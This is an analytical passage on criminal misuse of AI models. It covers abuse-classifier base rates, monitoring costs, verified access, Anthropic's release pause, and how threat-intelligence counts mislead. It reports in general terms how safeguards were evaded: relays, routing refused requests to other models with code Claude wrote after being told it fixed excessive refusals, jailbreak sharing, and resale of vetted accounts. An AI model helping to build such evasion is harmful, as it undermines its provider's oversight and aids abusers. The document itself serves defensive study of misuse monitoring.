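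Now suppose the provider also checks network data, which catches 80% of abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If this check's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, about 79 abusive accounts and 10 honest ones will fail both checks. About 89% of the accounts that fail both are abusive, and an investigator could review them all in just over a week. But the provider now misses 21 abusive accounts instead of one.

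Calculating with odds gives the same result. When a signal flags an account, it multiplies the odds that the account is abusive by the share of abusive accounts it catches, divided by the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags. This ratio is 0.99/0.01 = 99 for the classifier and 0.80/0.001 = 800 for the network check. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from the classifier raises them to about 1 to 101, and a flag from the network check then raises them to about 8 to 1.

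Multiplying in this way is valid only if the signals are independent, and they seldom are. A penetration tester may ask about exploits all day and also use an anonymous connection for work, which would trigger both signals. A programmer who uses a relay to get round a national block may have an odd location, a shared address and unusually heavy traffic, but these all come from the relay, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

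In the example, the network check wrongly flags about 1,000 honest accounts. The result depends on how many of them the classifier also wrongly flags.

| Honest accounts that both wrongly flag | All accounts that both flag | Share that are abusive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (unrelated mistakes) | 89 | 89% |
| 100 | 179 | 44% |
| 500 | 579 | 14% |
| 1,000 (complete overlap) | 1,079 | 7% |

A provider could therefore think that 90% of its flags were correct when most were wrong. Before it bans accounts automatically, it can check its accuracy by having people review a random sample of the accounts that both signals flag.

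Investigators can also get better results from the same classifier by using it where abuse is more common. If one in 20 accounts behind a known criminal relay were abusive, about 84% of the classifier's flags there would be correct. This is a good reason to trace relays and follow up outside tips.

A provider can tolerate more false alarms when the consequences are mild. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's safeguards detect certain topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the figure were exactly 5% and one session in 10,000 were abusive, at least 499 of every 500 interventions would affect someone with no bad intentions. That many false alarms would be unacceptable if the penalty were a ban, but they do much less harm when the penalty is a weaker answer.

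### What stricter monitoring costs

If the provider in the example banned everyone its classifier flagged, it would ban about 100 honest users for each abusive one. Banning only users flagged by both signals would reduce this to about one honest user for every eight abusive ones, if the signals' mistakes were unrelated. A wrongful ban can cut somebody off from their work or shut down a company's product that depends on the account. Counting successful appeals would understate the number of mistakes, because some wrongly banned users move to another provider instead of appealing.

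Monitoring also means that the provider stores conversations and sometimes has people read them. Some customers use services with zero data retention, where nobody keeps their requests afterwards. This protects confidential work but also hides abuse. The virologists' platform used such a service, and its users kept reaching Claude through similar ones after the bans. Anthropic argues that providers can safely offer advanced help with biology only if they retain some data. This retention would also affect honest laboratories.

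Relays make the privacy problem worse because people may not know whose servers they are using. Anthropic found that in ten days the Chinese company Moonshot AI had forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. One engineer's requests contained internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies. Anthropic therefore monitored people who had never chosen to use Claude, and described some of their work in a public report.

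Security researchers and biologists bear much of the burden of abuse monitoring because legitimate and harmful work can involve the same requests. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Their goals were largely medical, but the work could also have military uses. Anthropic's classifier let most of their requests through because it was designed to stop novices from making known weapons. A stricter classifier would have blocked medical research as well. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably tell what a user intends in work like this.

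Stricter safeguards can also push people towards models with weaker ones. The virologists' platform sent a competitor's model requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, Anthropic found a researcher using only its weakest models to study bird flu, and attributes this to the classifiers on the stronger ones. The researcher may also have had other reasons, such as price. Anthropic could still monitor this work and limit how much help the researcher got, but it would have seen none of the work if the researcher had downloaded an open-weight model.

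### Does friction pay?

Friction is anything that makes abuse slower, more expensive or less reliable without making it impossible. The case for friction is that many people will give up or settle for something worse, as casual booter customers did when police seized the sites, and that a large operation is hard to run on jailbreaks that soon stop working.

Making misuse harder sometimes deters well-funded organisations too. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu, which trades as Z.ai abroad, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and eventually gave up. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards, and they did get something from them.

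Critics can reply that the most determined people come back. The virologists' platform returned within days, and the people affiliated with Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready. AI may also make it easier to get around safeguards. The platform's developers used Claude to write much of the code that sent sensitive requests to other models, and told it the code was meant to fix excessive refusals.

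How much harm friction prevents depends on who does the harm. If 90 casual abusers each do one unit of harm and ten determined ones each do 50, the total is 590 units. Bans that stop 63 of the casual abusers and one of the determined ones would stop 64% of the people but only 19% of the harm. If the other nine had to use weaker models and each did 30% less harm as a result, the total reduction would rise to 42%, with more of it coming from the weaker models than from the bans.

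Counting banned accounts would miss that effect and could make monitoring look more successful than it was. Better measures would be how long people take to get back on after a ban and what they can do once they return. Anthropic gives this information for only a few cases, such as the virologists' platform.

### Verified access and the release pause

A provider can check who a user is before granting access, instead of guessing their intentions from a conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that the company offers under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Anthropic was more cautious in June, when it offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders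 and infrastructure providers.

Verification changes the starting odds in the base-rate example. A request for an exploit is much less suspicious from a security company that Anthropic has checked than from an account opened that morning. Anthropic can then keep strict safeguards for the public without obstructing every professional. Independent researchers may benefit less, since the announcement invites organisations to apply.

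Verification also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves, and forum sellers were already asking up to $600 for accounts they said were vetted. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen ways of getting access to an unreleased Claude model. Credentials also don't prove good intentions. One member of a Chinese hacking operation that Anthropic disrupted had been an intern at a security company.

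Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved Fable or Mythos. This is encouraging but weak evidence that their safeguards work, because the cases covered nine months and the public had access to Fable for only about two of those months, not counting the suspension in June.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company wanted safety and security measures to keep up with development. The pause will last until Anthropic has better internal systems for flagging harmful use, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes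 a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, mainly to protect its weights and improve its alignment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in the essay announcing these steps (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026) that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers choose and how they test them. The pause gives Anthropic time to work on its safeguards before more people can use a stronger model. Other companies can still release theirs, and criminals already use models from several companies.

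The reported condition for ending the pause does not include a target error rate. In the example, even if the classifier caught every abusive account instead of 99%, only about 1% of the accounts it flagged would be abusive. Reducing the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to about 9%. For half of the flagged accounts to be abusive without help from another signal, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one honest account in 10,000.

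## How analysts observe the trade and where they go wrong

Almost nobody outside the AI companies can read the requests criminals send to a model. Criminologists, journalists and security companies instead gather threat intelligence (information about attackers that defenders can act on) from forums, advertisements, leaks and conversations. Some widely repeated figures about criminal AI are wrong because somebody counted one thing and described it as another.

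### Six methods

Most large studies rely on scraping, in which a program copies forum pages or channel messages into a searchable archive. CrimeBB, the Cambridge archive that Hughes and colleagues used, covers more than 15 years, and other academics can use it under licence. Dupont and colleagues used the security company Flare's collection. In November 2025 Flare was copying about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces, as well as more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels.

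With archives this large, the findings depend heavily on how analysts search. Hughes and colleagues searched for words including "model" and "prompt", which matched 808,526 threads, but 88% of these were older than ChatGPT. Dupont and colleagues typed a question into Flare's AI search tool, read AI-written summaries of the results and kept about one in 78. They reported a starting pool of 692,333 posts, which is less than five days of collection at the November rate, so it is unclear how much of the archive they searched.

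Some of the people posting are not criminals. Governments and security companies place analysts on forums, and these analysts have to post regularly to keep their cover. Dupont and colleagues could not tell how many of their 1,661 contributors were analysts. Chatbots also write some of the posts.

A test purchase can show whether a service exists and which model it runs on. Simonovich tested two WormGPT variants, and counting keywords would have lumped them together as one product. Information Security Buzz reports that one variant's answers to questions included design details specific to Mixtral. But a tester sees the service only briefly and learns little about its other customers.

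Leaked databases and source code can reveal what sellers hide, such as how few of a chatbot's registered users have paid. Researchers cannot choose what leaks, though, and whoever leaks a database may have altered it first.

Researchers who crawl model-hosting sites can count uncensored models and trace their copies. They rely heavily on the makers' descriptions of the models, and they can't see how people use the models after downloading them.

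Interviews are the best way to learn about motives. WormGPT's maker told Krebs on Security that he had started "turning blackhat" (moving into crime) in 2019, that he now hoped to return to lawful work, and that WormGPT gave him a "bright future". But he was talking to a journalist about a product he sold to criminals, so he had good reason to present himself well.

Providers' logs are the best evidence of what people asked a model to do, but each company has logs only for its own models and usually keeps them private. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies and the press have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Findings are more reliable when two methods agree, as when Google's investigation confirmed what testers had inferred about Xanthorox.

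### How counts mislead

Press coverage prompts forum posts. In January 2025, a member of the crime forum XSS wrote that GhostGPT was all over the news and asked, "does it even exist". A keyword search would count both that question and a sale as mentions of GhostGPT. Hughes and colleagues found that forum talk about deepfakes and cloned voices in social engineering mostly concerned news reports. Some forums run chatbots that expand on news bulletins, so a story can produce posts even if no criminal is interested in it.

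Kaspersky (2024), a security company, found nearly 3,000 dark-web posts in 2023 about using ChatGPT and similar models for illegal purposes. TechRadar covered these findings in January 2024 under the headline *ChatGPT malware use is growing at an alarming rate*, although the monthly number of posts had peaked in March 2023 and Kaspersky had counted discussion rather than use.

KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025) found that mentions of malicious AI tools rose by 200% in 2024. In a press release, KELA (2025), which sells threat intelligence, presented its findings as a sign that criminals were rapidly improving their AI tactics. KELA also called WormGPT one of the most popular tools of 2024, although the original closed in August 2023. People who mentioned it in 2024 could have been using an imitation, discussing the news or looking for the original.

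Counting brand names can overstate how many models are on offer. Most of the lasting services that Ciancaglini and Sancho studied were wrappers around existing models, so ten listed services may use only two or three models.

Advertisements also greatly outnumber customers. Group-IB, another security company, identified at least three active sellers of criminal chatbots. They had more than 1,000 users and charged $30 to $200 a month. If 1,000 users paid, the sellers would take in a total of $30,000 to $200,000 a month.

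Even an accurate count can be hard to interpret. Group-IB found almost as many posts about jailbreaking in the first nine months of 2025 as in all of 2024, so the monthly rate rose by up to a third. People may have posted more to share jailbreaks that worked, or to find replacements for ones that had stopped working.

### From 6 million mentions to a crime wave

On 11 March 2026, Flashpoint (2026), a threat intelligence company, announced that AI-related illicit discussions had risen about 1,500%, from 362,000 mentions in November 2025 to more than 6 million in December. In a heading, the company called this a surge in "AI-related illicit activity", although the figures count mentions.

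Channel Insider's *Agentic AI Drives 1,500% Surge in Illicit Activity* (2026) appeared the same day with a second headline about a 1,500% surge in "AI-powered cybercrime", although the article correctly described a surge in discussions. OECD's *Agentic AI Drives Surge in Global Cybercrime, Identity Theft, and Ransomware* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, has the same date. It describes the 1,500% as growth in AI-enabled cybercrime and classifies the matter as an incident that has already caused harm. The OECD says the database does not represent its official views.

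The figure is also a doubtful measure of interest in AI. Criminals are unlikely to have become 17 times as interested in one month, and a single spammer could have had a large effect. A program that posted one advertisement 100 times a day in each of 1,000 channels would produce 3 million posts a month. Flashpoint has itself described heavy spamming in the channels where people sell these tools.

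Using November as the baseline made the rise look larger. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence* describes an earlier analysis that counted 2.6 million AI-related posts in five months, or about 520,000 a month. December's increase over that average would be about 1,050%.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) then counted over 22 million posts in the first half of 2026. That is about 3.7 million a month, nearly 40% below December if Flashpoint used the same counting method. Flashpoint doesn't mention a fall, but argues that criminals increasingly run AI tools on their own machines, where outsiders can't see them. That may be true, but post counts can't test the claim if a rise is taken as evidence that criminal AI is growing and a fall as evidence that it has gone private. Flashpoint also sells the monitoring it recommends as a defence.

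### The withdrawn 80% claim

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked in the cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

The study labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, without examining each attack for signs of AI. The total was 2,272 out of 2,811 attacks, or 80.83%. This result depends entirely on the eight labels, and it drops to 52% without LockBit, the largest group.

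The sources listed beside the groups' names look weak. For LockBit, Siegel and colleagues cite a US government overview of the group. For Akira, they cite a web page whose title predicts AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is after the period they studied. Only one of the eight titles describes a group as already using AI. That group, FunkSec, carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%. Some of the other sources may contain evidence not mentioned in their titles, but Siegel and colleagues would still need to show that AI played a part in the individual attacks.

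The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) stated that 80% of ransomware attacks were "now powered by AI". In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that the figure "isn't theoretical" and came from real-world data.

Security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others then criticized the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan had withdrawn it. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

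Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that companies investigating break-ins still mostly find stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is good evidence about how attackers get in, but they could still use AI for other parts of an attack, so it doesn't fully support Beaumont's conclusion that ransomware using generative AI "is not a thing". The share of ransomware attacks that used AI in 2023 and 2024 is unknown.

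### Sorting threads with a language model

Analysts increasingly use language models to sort threads because there are too many to read. Hughes and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that they ran on their own computers. They asked it to assign one of five labels to each of 97,895 threads. Two labels were for threads in which people said that AI-assisted coding had changed how they worked or had helped them overcome a barrier. Two covered other use or discussion of AI-assisted coding, and the last was "other".

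| Label | Threads |
|---|---|
| Using AI-assisted coding | 1,821 |
| Discussing AI-assisted coding | 432 |
| Changed how somebody works | 244 |
| Overcame a barrier | 106 |
| Other | 95,292 |

The researchers read the 2,603 threads not labeled "other" and found that roughly 80% were relevant to AI and AI-assisted coding, but the specific label was wrong in almost every case. An analyst who trusted the labels could have reported 350 threads in which criminals described AI changing their work or removing an obstacle, though nearly all of those 350 were mislabeled.

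The researchers had checked the model on 100 threads before the full run and found the results acceptable, but that sample was too small to test the rare labels. The model gave the two rarest labels to a combined 0.36% of threads, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 70% chance of containing neither. Checking 50 threads from each label after the run would have exposed the problem.

The 80% figure also doesn't count relevant threads the model missed. If even 2% of the threads in "other" were relevant, the model would have missed about 1,900 and found about 2,100. Overall accuracy would hide this, because a program that put every thread in "other" would agree with the model 97% of the time.

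Even when the threads the model selected were relevant, someone who read only those would have wrongly concluded that forum members mainly used AI to write code. The selected threads were longer and more detailed than those in the random samples, and overwhelmingly about AI-assisted coding, because that was what the researchers had asked for. The random samples included more common uses of AI that were missing from the model's selection.

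This was one fairly small model with one set of instructions, and current models would probably label the threads more accurately. The selection would still be limited, because even a more accurate model would return only what the researchers thought to ask for.

### Better indicators

Analysts can learn more from prices, disputes, repeat purchases and how long a product keeps working than from mentions, because this evidence reflects what happened to people who bought the product or tried to use it.

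| Measure | A rise could mean | A fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an account or service | Stronger safeguards, faster bans or more demand | Weaker safeguards, more competition or less trust in sellers |
| How long a jailbreak or account lasts | Slower detection, or fewer people using each one | Faster detection, or wider sharing |
| Refund disputes per 100 sales | More fakes, more interrupted services or more faith in arbitration | Better products, or buyers who no longer bother to complain |
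| Share of buyers who return | A useful product, fewer new customers or goods that need frequent replacement | Disappointed buyers, or many new ones |

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking prices for sexual images made without consent, which should be higher when safeguards work. In 2023, one forum seller charged $1 for a picture or $8 for ten. By 2026, nudification websites typically charged 10 to 50 cents. Weaker safeguards could explain the lower price, but so could cheaper computing or more competition. A useful price series would follow the same service over time and record what buyers paid, since even one seller's advertised prices can differ.

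Account prices are easier to interpret alongside sales volume and how long the accounts last. Google attributed the 2026 rise to demand. Faster bans could also have raised prices, but accounts would then have stopped working sooner. If accounts lasted as long as before and sellers sold more of them, demand would be the better explanation.

Researchers can measure how long jailbreaks last by testing the same prompts every day, but their average has to include prompts that still work when the study ends. If six of ten prompts fail after an average of five days and the other four still work after 30, the average for all ten is at least 15 days.

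The timing of refund disputes can help analysts identify their cause. If customers of several unrelated chatbots complain on the same day, a provider has probably cut off a model that those chatbots all used. Complaints about a single seller are more likely to result from fraud.

Repeat purchases are probably the best sign that a product is useful, but analysts rarely see them without payment records or a leaked database. A customer who renews a chatbot subscription for six months presumably finds it useful, whereas someone who buys six accounts in a month may only be replacing banned ones.

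In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, Benoît Dupont suggested a simpler measure, tracking the share of criminal products on sale that claim to use AI, because sellers have little reason to hide a selling point. He cautioned that "advertising does not mean adoption". The share could also fall as AI becomes routine and sellers stop mentioning it. One seller in his study already promoted a program by stressing that AI had not written it.

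Dupont also recommends watching for growth in reported scams, intercepted phishing messages and new accounts on platforms that scammers use. These signs are closer to actual harm, but fraud can grow for many reasons, so investigators would still have to find out whether AI was involved.

### Who hears about a finding

An analyst who discovers a working jailbreak can report it privately to the provider, which can fix it before more people copy it. But the provider may not answer, as Shen and colleagues found with most of the organisations they contacted.

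Other providers may have the same weakness. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. They do this confidentially, so outsiders can't easily judge how much they share or how quickly. Dupont and colleagues want governments to encourage or require AI companies to share threat intelligence with the authorities and with one another.

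Publishing a claim lets other researchers check it, which is how the 80% figure was withdrawn. It also shows sellers how analysts identify them, so some analysts send the technical details to the provider and publish only a general description.

The police can act on stolen accounts or abuse images, but usually not on a jailbreak prompt. Their operations can also cut off a source of evidence for researchers. XSS supplied 49 of the 163 threads in the study by Dupont and colleagues, more than any other forum, and police shut it down in the last month the study covered.

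Dupont and colleagues suggest that the authorities could flood markets with fake AI products and plant stories about criminals whom AI tools had exposed. This might deter buyers, but it would also make the forum data less reliable, because later researchers could mistake the fake products for real ones and the planted stories for criminals' own experiences.

### Research ethics and free advertising

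Forum researchers rarely ask for consent, since asking thousands of anonymous people is impractical. Hughes and colleagues relied on British Society of Criminology guidelines that allow research without consent in publicly accessible communities when a study concerns group behaviour. They did not try to identify anyone, withheld the forums' names and changed the wording of every quotation. They also ran the language model locally so the posts never left their control. Researchers can also face disturbing material or retaliation, and the team had access to mental health support.

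Dupont and colleagues replaced members' nicknames but published the forum, date and text of each quotation. Someone with access to a forum could search it for an English quotation and probably find the account that posted it. Exact quotations make a study easier to verify but weaken the protection that a changed nickname provides.

Test purchases fund sellers, including rippers. Researchers can limit this by using free samples or buying the shortest subscription, though a brief test is less likely to reveal whether the service keeps working.

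A report that names a seller may also bring in customers. After hearing about DarkGPT, one XSS member asked others for a link, having heard that the versions on Google were all scams. Another replied that it sounded like marketing aimed at beginners. Press coverage can help people sell fakes under a famous name, even if the original product never worked.

Publicity can also hurt a seller, as WormGPT's makers complained, but Unit 42 notes that the damage was already done when the service closed. Reports are less likely to advertise sellers if they leave out addresses and contact details and don't repeat untested claims.
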